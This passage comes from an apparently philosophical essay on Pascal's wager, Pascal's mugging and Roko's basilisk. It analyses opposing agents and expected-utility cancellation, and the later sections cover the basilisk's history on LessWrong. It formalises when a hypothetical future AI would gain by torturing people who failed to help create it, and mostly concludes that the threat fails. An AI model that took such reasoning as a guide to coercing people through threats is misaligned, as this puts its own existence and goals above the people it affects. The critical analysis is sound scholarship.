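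The general condition for complying, (p − q)L + rR − sS > c, already covers opposing agents. The possibility that they exist can raise q, the chance of punishment after complying, or s, the chance of a reward for refusing. Pascal has no evidence for such agents, but he has hardly any evidence for the mugger's powers either.

### The many-gods objection

Critics of Pascal's wager have argued along these lines since the eighteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* explains that Pascal wanted to show that believing in God is the best bet. The wager offers no evidence that God exists. Carrier describes the wager as resting on a veiled threat because it relies partly on the fear of damnation.

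The French philosopher Denis Diderot replied to Pascal's wager that an imam could reason the same way, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager about God*. If there is a chance that God saves only Muslims, the argument for becoming a Christian is equally an argument for becoming a Muslim. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, points out that this doesn't yet help unbelievers, because Christians and Muslims each have some chance of heaven and unbelievers have none. Adding a god who saves everyone gives unbelievers a chance too, but believers gain the same chance and keep the one they already had. To match them, unbelievers need a god who prefers unbelievers.

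Philosophers writing about Pascal's Wager have imagined several such agents. Martin (1983), in *Pascal’s Wager as an Argument for Not Believing in God*, describes a Perverse Master who sends people to hell for believing in any supernatural being, including himself, and sends everyone else to heaven. The "Professor's God" rewards people who stay sceptical for lack of evidence and punishes those who take up religion out of self-interest, as the wager recommends. The reward need not come from an agent. Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober suggested that undiscovered laws of nature might give atheists eternal pleasure and theists eternal pain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* mention pleasure machines.

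| | God exists | The Perverse Master exists | Neither exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe in God | Infinite gain | Infinite loss | Small loss |
| Believe in neither | Infinite loss | Infinite gain | Small gain |

Martin argues that the infinite gains and losses cancel, whatever their probabilities, leaving only the last column, so it is better not to believe. But infinity minus infinity is undefined, and Duncan gives a good reason not to treat it as zero. He imagines an urn with a million marbles, all black except for one white one. One lottery ticket wins if a player draws a black marble, and another wins if he draws the white one. If the prize is eternal happiness, both tickets have infinite expected utility, but anyone would choose the first. Probabilities must still matter, then, when the stakes are infinite.

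Jackson and Rogers (2019), in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, propose adding up the happiness and suffering each choice would bring over longer and longer finite periods, and seeing which choice is ahead in the long run. By this method, people should back the likelier god if the rewards and punishments are otherwise the same. Someone who finds Mougin and Sober's laws more likely than any god should remain an atheist, though Jackson and Rogers think few people are in that position.

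The severity of the punishment also matters. In one example, a man called Peter gives Islam, Hinduism and Mormonism a 3 percent chance each, and Christianity 1 percent. All four offer the same eternal happiness, but the Muslim and Christian hells are twice as bad as the others. Peter does best by choosing Islam, because he would be punished more severely for wrongly rejecting it than for wrongly rejecting Hinduism or Mormonism.

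Jackson and Rogers also discuss an objection from Homer Simpson, who worries that people who worship the wrong god make the real one "madder and madder" each time they go to church. If gods punish rival worshippers more than atheists, it may be safest to worship no god. Jackson and Rogers reply that most religions ask for many of the same things, such as prayer and help for the poor. They compare two children invited to a parent's wedding anniversary. One brings a gift the parent didn't want, while the other stays away and says the parent doesn't exist. But they concede that someone who shares Homer's theology may be rational to avoid religion.

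### Leaving gods out

Many defenders of the wager would leave the stranger gods out of the calculation. The Christian philosopher William Lane Craig, on his website Reasonable Faith, calls gods such as Odin and Zeus so improbable that we can safely ignore them. This is hard to reconcile with the usual form of the wager, which is meant to work however improbable God is. If small probabilities can count in favour of believing, they can presumably count against it too.

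Jeff Jordan instead counts only gods who belong to a living religious tradition, because generations of thoughtful people have examined the claims made about them. Pasternack (2012), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, objects that those generations also thought the stars were glimmers of heaven and that demons spread disease. Jordan's test also may not exclude every awkward case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a form of atheistic Buddhism in which people reach nirvana by clearing their minds, and believing in God is one obstacle to doing so.

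Pasternack prefers to exclude gods for reasons within decision theory. A trickster like the Norse god Loki might grant heaven on a whim, so nobody can calculate the value of betting on him. A god who saves everyone isn't worth betting on, because the bet makes no difference. Nobody can sincerely wager on a god who forbids wagering, since the wager would break his rule.

That last argument shows only that a wagerer can't choose such a god. The god could still punish her for wagering on another god, so the possibility that it exists counts against every wager. An unbeliever doesn't have to believe in the Perverse Master to benefit from him. Pascal could also benefit from an opposing agent just by keeping his wallet.

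Evidence is a better reason for treating gods differently. Feser (2025), in *Mackie on Pascal’s Wager*, accepts that the philosopher J. L. Mackie's version of the many-gods objection succeeds against someone who finds every religion as far-fetched as elves or witches. But a person who already finds Christianity very plausible isn't choosing among equally unlikely gods, and Feser suggests that she could reasonably let the wager settle her remaining doubts. For Pascal in the alley, much therefore depends on whether anything makes the mugger's story more plausible than its opposite.

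### Many muggers

In Hiller and Hasan's continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, a stranger interrupts as Pascal is reaching for his wallet. The stranger points to the mugger's associates, who have gathered in the alley, and says that if Pascal refuses, one of them might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss precisely because he refused. The mugger calls this outlandish. Pascal reminds him that they had agreed not to give a probability of zero to anything possible.

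Hiller and Hasan call a possibility "decision-theoretically salient" when a person has included it in her calculation. The mugger has made one remote possibility salient by mentioning it. Refusing carries equally remote possibilities, but nobody has mentioned them, so Pascal has left them out. Once he notices them, he can pair each remote benefit of paying with an equally likely and equally large benefit of refusing, and ignore both. For example, the wallet might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink if he takes it home, but it is just as likely to land in Pascal's sink if Pascal keeps it.

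If all the remote possibilities cancel out in this way, the only remaining consideration is the loss of the wallet, so Pascal should keep it. The same argument applies to Yudkowsky's version, which involves a threat. For every possible being who would kill an enormous number of people unless Pascal paid, there is another who would kill the same number if he paid.

Pascal still counts small probabilities when opposite possibilities don't cancel them out. He counts the tiny chance that the emissions from one car journey will do serious harm, because driving is more likely to make the climate worse than better. The mugger then points out that he might knock Pascal out at any of countless moments in the next few seconds, and that the chance of a blow at any particular moment is minute. Pascal steps back anyway, because doing so makes a blow less likely at every one of those moments without making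 a matching set of blows more likely. Unlike simple probability thresholds, then, the argument doesn't depend on how finely one describes the outcomes.

Hiller and Hasan also apply their method to Balfour's story about the brewery and the vaccine, but only where a small risk to future people has a counterpart on the other side. They think at least some of these risks have one.

### What remains after cancelling

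The two probabilities must match almost exactly for the possible rewards to cancel out. Suppose the mugger has a 1.00 × 10<sup>−16</sup> chance of rewarding Pascal for paying, and an opposing agent has a 0.99 × 10<sup>−16</sup> chance of giving him the same reward for refusing. If the wallet is worth 1 unit of utility, paying still has the higher expected utility whenever the reward is worth more than 10<sup>18</sup> units.

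| Reward on each side | Expected value from the mugger | Expected value from the opposing agent | Remainder in favour of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 10,000 | 9,900 | 100 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 1,000,000 | 990,000 | 10,000 |

In the top row, the opposing agent removes almost all of the mugger's advantage, and Pascal is indifferent between paying and refusing. With rewards 100 times larger, the same small imbalance is worth 100 wallets, so he should pay. In general, paying is better when the difference between the two probabilities is greater than c/H, where c is the value of the wallet and H is the size of the reward.

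Duncan derives nearly the same condition for Pascal's wager by replacing the infinite reward with an extremely large finite one, H. Believing is better if a god who favours Christians is likelier than a god who favours sceptics by more than f/H, where f is the worldly utility lost by believing. As H grows, f/H approaches zero, so even a tiny advantage in probability is enough to make believing better.

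A mugger can therefore overcome any approximate balance between the two probabilities by promising a larger reward. With a reward of 10<sup>18</sup>, Pascal can refuse if the opposing agent is at least 99 percent as likely as the mugger to deliver. With a reward of 10<sup>30</sup>, the two probabilities have to match to within about one part in 100 trillion.

Yudkowsky raised this problem in the post that introduced Pascal's mugging. He thought that the many possible gods easily defeated the original wager, because infinite rewards are all the same size and cancel. Finite rewards cancel only if their probabilities match exactly, and otherwise the tiny differences between them would dominate the decision. (Duncan's lottery suggests that the infinite case is no easier.) By the version of Occam's razor he was using, a being who kills people if you pay is about as probable as one who kills them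 if you don't. But a being whose description is one bit longer is half as probable. If the opposing agent had the longer description, the remainder in the top row of the table would be 50 instead of 1.

The remainder can also favour refusing. If the opposing agent's probability were 1.01 × 10<sup>−16</sup> and the reward were 10<sup>20</sup>, refusing would be better by about 100 wallets. Pascal would then have to refuse even if it meant losing dozens of other wallets, so tiny probabilities would still control his decision.

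Hiller and Hasan have a good reply to the charge that an exact match would be a coincidence. Their stranger grants that some of these possibilities may be objectively more likely than others. But only Pascal's own expectations have to balance, and he has no reason to favour either side. Similarly, someone who knows that a coin is biased, but not which way, can reasonably treat heads and tails as equally likely. The balance is then exact without being a coincidence, but it lasts only while Pascal has no evidence that distinguishes the two sides.

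### What the mugger's words are evidence of

Unlike the opposing agents, who have said nothing, the mugger has made a promise. In the dialogue, he complains that this should earn him some extra trust.

Hiller and Hasan answer with Bayes' theorem. A statement supports a hypothesis only if people would be more likely to make it when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. A fraud has a good reason to claim magical powers and ask for a wallet, but someone who had such powers would have little need for the wallet. The request is therefore evidence that the mugger doesn't have the powers he claims.

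Suppose Pascal starts with a 10<sup>−16</sup> chance that a given stranger has such powers. Suppose also that one in a thousand ordinary strangers would tell him this story, but only one in a million strangers with the powers would. When he hears the story, the probability should fall to about 10<sup>−19</sup>.

This alone doesn't justify refusing, because the mugger can make up for it by promising a thousand times as much. Pascal also has to consider which response the mugger would reward if he had the powers. He might reward the opposite of what he said, but his words seem to make the stated reward at least slightly more likely. Suppose the chance is 60 percent that he would reward only payment and 40 percent that he would reward only refusal. The difference in probability in favour of paying is then 0.2 × 10<sup>−19</sup>, and a promise of 10<sup>21</sup> days is still worth 20 wallets.

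Commenters on Yudkowsky's post disagreed about whether the mugger's threat counts as evidence. One argued that it should count for something, because people keep their word more often than chance. Another replied that we shouldn't assume honesty from someone with an obvious motive to lie. A third pointed out that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might also cause untold deaths outside our simulation, but nobody avoids typing it. That comparison works only if the threat is no better evidence than the letters are about which response is dangerous. Even if the threat is very weak evidence, the mugger can raise the stakes until it matters.

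Pascal also has to consider hidden beings who might be watching. Some would reward him for refusing muggers, and others for being generous to them. The mugger's speech provides little evidence about either kind. Suppose Pascal gives each kind a probability of about 10<sup>−16</sup>. The mugger's words add only 0.2 × 10<sup>−19</sup> in favour of paying. If the hidden beings who reward refusal are 0.02 percent more likely than those who reward payment, they cancel this out. If they are any more likely than that, Pascal should refuse.

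So even a slight reason to expect more opposing agents than supporters of the mugger would be enough to justify refusing in this example.

### Reasons to expect opposing agents

Duncan looks for a reason of this kind in the case of the wager. Scripture describes a god who favours Christians, but no scripture describes one who favours sceptics. Duncan considers scripture weak evidence, but enough to matter when the stakes are so large. He therefore looks for a consideration to weigh against it and finds one in morality.

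Duncan thinks either god would be acting wrongly by denying people salvation because of their honest beliefs, so both are very unlikely if God is morally perfect. But the wager is addressed to people who lack sufficient evidence that God exists. Among them, the sceptics are respecting the evidence and the new believers are going beyond it. A god who provided too little evidence and rewarded people for noticing would be strange, but one who rewarded them for believing anyway would be even stranger. Duncan thinks this makes the sceptics' god somewhat more plausible.

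Duncan thinks nobody could tell whether the moral or the scriptural considerations are stronger, and that the wager therefore doesn't favour either choice. He doesn't claim that the considerations balance exactly. He answers the objection that a god might be morally imperfect by arguing that scripture describes a perfect god, so an imperfect god who favoured Christians would lose the support of scripture too.

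Bostrom's mugger appeals to Pascal's self-interest, so a being who valued honest reasoning might well prefer a Pascal who refused. This argument is less convincing for Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens other people. Someone who hands over five dollars in case countless lives depend on it may be gullible but isn't greedy, and a good being might think better of him for it.

Each successful threat encourages more, which gives any agent who might be a target later another motive to want other people to refuse now. Such an agent could reward refusal, or punish compliance as governments do when they ban ransom payments. Fewer agents seem to have a motive to want people to give in, since threats mainly benefit those who make them. If anything, then, Pascal should expect this motive to produce more agents who oppose the mugger than agents who support the mugger.

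Discouraging extortion is a weaker reason for a hidden being to punish payment than it first appears. A ban discourages payments because people know about it. A hidden being who never announces its policy can influence only those who guess that it exists, and few muggers or targets will. A being who disliked extortion could also stop the mugger directly. That would make the mugger less likely to carry out his threat, but it wouldn't give Pascal a reason to fear paying.

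Powerful threateners might also exist, and they would want to punish anyone who refused in the hope of pleasing an opposing agent. Martin considers a similar regress. He adds an Anti-Perverse Master, who rewards belief in himself or the Perverse Master, and accepts that people could keep inventing gods forever. He concludes that the gods' rewards and punishments would cancel out in the long run. But the series has no last god, so it is unclear what justifies that conclusion.

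Pascal might decide that he can't tell which side is more likely, which is different from judging them equally likely. If each probability could be anywhere between 0.5 × 10<sup>−16</sup> and 1.5 × 10<sup>−16</sup>, and each reward is 10<sup>18</sup>, paying could be up to 100 wallets better or worse than refusing. The value of the one wallet he would keep is too small to settle which is better. Hiller and Hasan need the two sides to be equal to conclude that Pascal should keep his wallet. On Duncan's weaker verdict, keeping it is rational, but we can't say that paying would be a mistake.

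Jackson and Rogers give another reason for refusing the mugger. Any decision about money might affect a person's afterlife, since most religions care about generosity to the poor. These infinite stakes outweigh any finite reward the mugger promises, and Pascal may have better uses for his money. But this reasoning applies to ordinary threats too. When Alice threatens to destroy Bob's money, he would first have to consider what every possible god thinks of paying extortionists. The 25 percent chance that she presses the button would matter only if the gods' reactions balanced out. Jackson and Rogers accept that finite consequences only break ties between options whose infinite consequences are equally good.

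### When the sums do not converge

A complete calculation would include every possible promise and every possible being, and it may have no answer. Hiller and Hasan show how easily this happens. Their Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can deliver x days of bliss at 1 in 10<sup>6</sup> × (x + 1,000). The probability falls as the promise grows, so no promise is worth as much as a millionth of a day. Pascal doesn't yet know what the mugger will offer, so he guesses that the chance of a promise of x days is 1/2<sup>x</sup>. Adding up all the possible promises gives him about two billionths of a day. (The paper prints about one billionth, which makes no difference to the argument.)

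The mugger then introduces his boss. Whenever he promises x days, she will have 2<sup>x</sup> others silently promise the same. This exactly cancels the 1/2<sup>x</sup>, so each possible size of promise now adds x/(10<sup>6</sup> × (x + 1,000)) days to the total, an amount that approaches a millionth of a day as x increases. There are infinitely many sizes, so the total is infinite. Pascal says there is only one chance in 10<sup>18</sup> that the boss is serious, but dividing an infinite total by 10<sup>18</sup> leaves it infinite. He could choose a probability function that falls faster, but he admits that he would do so only to avoid this result.

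Hiller and Hasan would pair this series with a matching series of rewards for refusing. But with infinitely many possibilities, the answer depends on how one pairs them. Suppose each possible mugger adds 1 unit of expected utility to paying, and each possible opposing agent adds 1 unit to refusing. If Pascal pairs the first mugger with the first opposing agent, the second with the second, and so on, nothing is left over. But he could instead pair the second mugger with the first opposing agent, the third with the second, and so on. Every opposing agent still has a partner, but the first mugger is left over, so paying seems 1 unit better. If he starts with the 101st mugger, paying seems 100 units better.

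A natural way to choose among these pairings is to match each being with one who would do the same thing after the opposite response. This seems reasonable, but it isn't part of standard expected-utility theory. It also brings back the need for exact balance, because if every pair leaves even a hundredth of a unit in favour of paying, the total is still infinite.

Without some such addition, expected-utility theory doesn't determine whether Pascal should pay the mugger or refuse. The same problem affects decisions that don't involve muggers. The philosopher Anthony Duff argued that if infinite rewards are possible, every action has some chance of leading to one, so all actions have the same infinite expected utility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of brushing your teeth, which you would no longer have any reason to do.

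Jackson and Rogers answer a similar worry about infinitely many gods by pointing out that nobody can consider every possibility when making a decision. That is true, but Pascal still needs to know which possibilities he may ignore. If he considers the possibility that the mugger has the powers he claims, but ignores equally probable beings who would punish compliance or reward refusal, he makes the mistake that Hiller and Hasan identified.

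Opposing agents are much more useful to a target whose utility has a limit, because the sums then converge and a rough balance may be enough. Suppose no reward could be worth more than 10<sup>17</sup> happy days to Pascal. With no opposing agent, the mugger's best promise would have an expected value of 10 wallets, and Pascal should pay. If an opposing agent were 95 percent as likely to deliver the same reward for refusing, the net expected reward for paying would be only half a wallet, and the mugger couldn't increase it by promising more. Pascal should then keep his wallet, as he should whenever the opposing agent is more than 90 percent as likely as the mugger to deliver the reward.

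## A threat from an agent that does not yet exist

Unlike Pascal's mugger, the threatener in Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from 2010, has made no demand or threat. It is an artificial intelligence that doesn't exist yet, and its targets have to work out for themselves that it might punish them. A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. The name stuck because, if the argument were right, just learning about it would put people in danger.

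### What happened on LessWrong

The argument appeared on LessWrong, a community blog founded by Yudkowsky. Its members often discussed how to build a benevolent superintelligence, as well as timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. In July 2010 a user called Roko suggested that such a superintelligence might have committed to punishing people who knew that humanity was at risk but did not give all their disposable income to reducing that risk. Fear of punishment would make people give more, which would make the AI more likely to exist. He thought it would particularly target people who had considered this argument, because they were better able to predict what it would do.

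According to Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, Roko meant the story as a reason not to build an AI of this kind. People often retell it as an appeal for donations instead. Roko also suggested a cheap way to escape the threat by buying a lottery ticket and resolving to donate any winnings. If every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, as one interpretation of quantum mechanics holds, then some version of the buyer wins and donates the money.

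Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject. He later said he had never thought Roko was right, but had feared that somebody might find a version of the argument that worked, and saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it. The ban drew far more attention to the argument, and Yudkowsky came to see the deletion as a huge mistake. LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015.

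The evidence about how the post affected readers is thin. Roko reported that one person at Yudkowsky's research institute had already had terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky's deletion notice mentioned "actual psychological damage to at least some readers" but gave no details. Distressed readers also wrote to RationalWiki, a sceptics' website. Its article *Roko's basilisk* points out that the ban had hidden many of the counterarguments from them. The anthropologist Beth Singler, in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, describes "uproar and anxiety" on the forum. But the Alignment Forum says that most LessWrong users rejected the argument, and that outlets claiming otherwise have cited little except the ban.

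The best figures come from a 2016 survey of LessWrong's readers. *Roko's basilisk* reports that 8.8 percent had felt some anxiety about the idea, and another 11.8 percent also had but said they worried about everything. Of 1,518 people, 93 had worried for a day or more at a stretch, and 13 for a month or more. About 5 percent thought the argument was correct. People chose whether to take part, and those most upset by the idea may have already left the site, so the survey could understate the harm.

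### The argument in four steps

Versions of the argument differ, but the one that asks people to help goes roughly as follows:

1. A powerful AI may exist one day and be able to punish people who are alive now.
2. It would benefit from people having helped to create it.
3. It would punish those who knew this and didn't help.
4. The prospect of punishment gives people a reason to help now.

The least doubtful part of the first premise is that a powerful AI is possible. It is less certain that the AI could punish its target. If the target had died, the AI would have to recreate her and punish the copy. RationalWiki's article objects that much of the information needed to recreate her would be lost, and that the threat has no force for someone who doesn't regard the copy as herself. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because most people wouldn't want anyone tortured on their account.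 A target who was still alive when the AI came to exist could be punished without being copied.

The second premise is fairly plausible for a benevolent AI. About 150,000 people die every day, so if the AI could have saved them, arriving one second earlier would have saved one or two lives. It is harder to say whether any particular person's help would have made that difference. The novelist Charles Stross points out that if the AI grows out of a much simpler program that keeps improving itself, people today have only a very indirect role in its existence. They might also help create an AI with different goals, which would be no use to this one.

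### Why punish anyone afterwards?

Once the AI exists, each person has either helped or not. Punishing someone uses resources and can't make the AI exist any sooner, so the AI is in the same position as Alice after Bob has refused. It won't punish anyone, whether it follows CDT or EDT. In the EDT case, this is because the AI already knows who helped, so punishing people would give it no new evidence about that.

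Concern for its reputation doesn't give the AI a reason to punish. During the ban, one LessWrong user threatened to email political bloggers each time the moderators deleted a post, in order to make a global catastrophe slightly more likely. Yudkowsky didn't give in. The user had some reason to follow through, since the moderators might then take the next warning more seriously. The AI would have no reason to repeat its threat, because nobody can help create something that already exists.

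Roko had a different kind of agent in mind. If a person today could read the AI's program and see that it would punish her for not helping, the program would determine both what the AI does later and what she expects now. Punishing her might then be worthwhile for an AI that followed timeless decision theory or FDT, because it could treat her decision to help as depending on its policy, much as Nora treated the blackmailer's prediction as depending on hers.

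Schwarz thinks FDT is wrong, but that doesn't refute the third premise, which requires only that the AI follow the theory. Its makers could even build it to punish people regardless of which decision theory is correct. The makers would then be the threateners, and the threat would be an ordinary commitment of the kind Schelling described. They could also choose not to build it that way. Yudkowsky said that if he expected some design to torture people who hadn't helped, he would build a different one. He also denied that an AI that tortured people could count as benevolent. Roko had tried to answer this objection by calling the punishment unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian".

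### What people would have to know

Nobody can read the program of an AI that no one has designed, so people can't check whether it would really punish them for not helping. This matters even if the AI follows functional decision theory (FDT), because punishing helps it only if people are more likely to help an AI that would really punish them than one that wouldn't.

Suppose that 1,000 people know the argument, that each helper adds 1,000 units to the AI's utility, and that each punishment subtracts 1 unit.

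| What people can tell about the AI | Helpers if it would punish | Helpers if it wouldn't | Net gain from punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little about whether it would punish | 20 | 19 | 1,000 − 980 = 20 |
| Nothing | 20 | 20 | 0 − 980 = −980 |
| A little, and the threat puts them off | 19 | 20 | −1,000 − 981 = −1,981 |

In the top row, the threat brings in one extra helper, whose help just offsets what the AI loses by punishing the other 980 people. In the middle row, 20 people are frightened enough to help, but they would have been just as frightened of an AI that never punished anyone, so the AI does better by punishing no one.

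Yudkowsky made this objection in 2014. An AI in this position would want people to believe that it will punish them, but would rather not use resources to do it. To rule out a bluff, people would need very detailed knowledge of the AI, and he thought that nobody, including him, could get it even if they tried. Decision theorists usually stipulate such knowledge in their examples. In the "retro blackmail" case from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), for instance, the blackmailer has a copy of the target's original source code. Roko's argument requires the target to have comparable knowledge of the threatener.

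The bottom row is also a real possibility. One commenter on LessWrong said that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates than to raise money, and Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. Punishing only people who know about the threat also gives everyone a reason to avoid learning about it and to keep it from others, as Yudkowsky tried to do. An AI with this policy would lose some of the help it wanted.

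### If people would refuse anyway

If none of the 1,000 people would help under threat, the AI would lose 1,000 units and gain nothing by punishing them all. The Alignment Forum therefore recommends a policy of never giving in to blackmail while accepting trades that benefit both sides. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the same response to Nora's blackmailer.

Refusing is easier to defend here than it was for Nora, who had already received the letter. The AI hasn't decided anything yet. When it does, it can look up who helped, so a person's refusal could be an ordinary cause of its decision. Someone who thinks Nora should pay can therefore consistently refuse the AI. People also have the advantage in any race to commit, because the AI will be able to see what they did, but they can't see what it has committed to.

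But one person's refusal may not protect her. In the top row of the table, an AI that applied a single rule to everyone would find it worthwhile to punish all 980 people who didn't help, including those no threat could have persuaded. It would save money by sparing them, but only if it could tell them apart from people who had wavered. According to the Alignment Forum, nobody has proved whether theories like FDT always resist blackmail.

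### AIs that would punish the helpers

Yudkowsky pointed out in the original discussion that one could just as reasonably imagine an AI with the opposite policy. RationalWiki's article gives an example from Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer blames humanity for its tortured existence and torments the last five survivors. Anyone who expected that AI should try to stop people from building it. Outside fiction, one blogger came to believe that unfriendly AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save the world.

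A benevolent AI might also oppose the threat. Yudkowsky suggested that it could cancel the effects of anything people did because of blackmail, so that blackmailers would gain nothing. In 2020 Roko said that his argument had the same many-gods problem as Pascal's wager.

As in the alley case, a rough balance between the two sides is enough only if the stakes are limited. But here there is even less reason to favour either side, because the AI hasn't said anything.

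### Which objections depend on a decision theory

| Objection | Does it depend on a contested theory? |
|---|---|
| Punishing people can't change the past | Yes. It settles the matter for an AI that follows CDT or EDT, but not for one that follows FDT |
| People can't tell whether the AI would punish them | No. Without that knowledge, punishing gains nothing even under FDT |
| The threat gains nothing if people would refuse | No, provided the AI can tell that they would. Refusing an AI that is certain to punish would need FDT or something like it |
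| Other AIs might punish helpers | No. Any theory that weighs outcomes by their probability has to count them |

The usual first objection, that the AI would have no reason to punish anyone, is therefore the easiest for a defender to resist. The objection about knowledge is harder to escape, because the theories that could give the AI a reason to punish also require its policy to make a difference to what people do.

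### What the argument would need

A defender's best reply is that people don't have to simulate the AI to know what it would do. A person can know what a calculator will show without knowing anything about its circuits, because she can do the sum herself. If there were a sound argument that any AI with certain goals would punish people, people could follow it now and the AI could follow it later. *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans* holds that a superintelligence would probably consider ideas that might influence the beings who created it. If the AI loses almost nothing by punishing, a very weak influence is enough. In the example above, if it lost 0.001 units per punishment instead of 1, one extra helper in a million people would roughly make up for punishing everybody else.

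This reply reduces how much influence the threat needs, but doesn't show that the threat has any, or that it would make people more willing to help. The AI might follow the same reasoning and conclude that people who understood it would refuse, or would try to stop anyone from building the AI. Nobody has produced an argument that rules this out. A benevolent AI also couldn't treat torture as having almost no downside, since the victims' suffering would matter to it.

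For the threat to work, then, two conditions have to hold. Let d be the amount by which a policy of punishing raises the chance that a person helps, compared with a policy of not punishing. Let h be her chance of helping if the AI would punish, G the value of her help to the AI, and K the cost of punishing her. Punishing is worthwhile for the AI only if

d × G > (1 − h) × K.

The second condition is the target's own. As for the bank teller, complying is worthwhile only if (p − q)L > c. Here p is the chance that some AI punishes her for not helping, and q the chance that some AI punishes her for helping. (This leaves out any rewards, and any good her help would do for other reasons.)

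For p to be high, several conditions have to hold together. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 1/2 chance of a sufficiently powerful AI, a 1/10 chance that it could punish this person, a 1/100 chance that it would adopt a policy of punishment if the policy were worthwhile, and a 1/1,000 chance that the policy influences people's choices enough to be worthwhile. If each figure assumes that the earlier conditions hold, p is one in two million. If no AI would punish helpers, the punishment has to be more than two million times as bad as the burden of helping. If q is nine tenths of p, it has to be more than 20 million times as bad.

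Roko put the danger much higher, at about 1 in 500. If p − q were that large, the punishment would need to be only 500 times as bad as giving up one's disposable income, and prolonged torture might well be. So his conclusion that the threat was serious followed from his estimate, but he had no good evidence for the estimate. In his version, giving half one's income provides no protection, since the AI punishes everyone who knew of the threat and gave less than everything.
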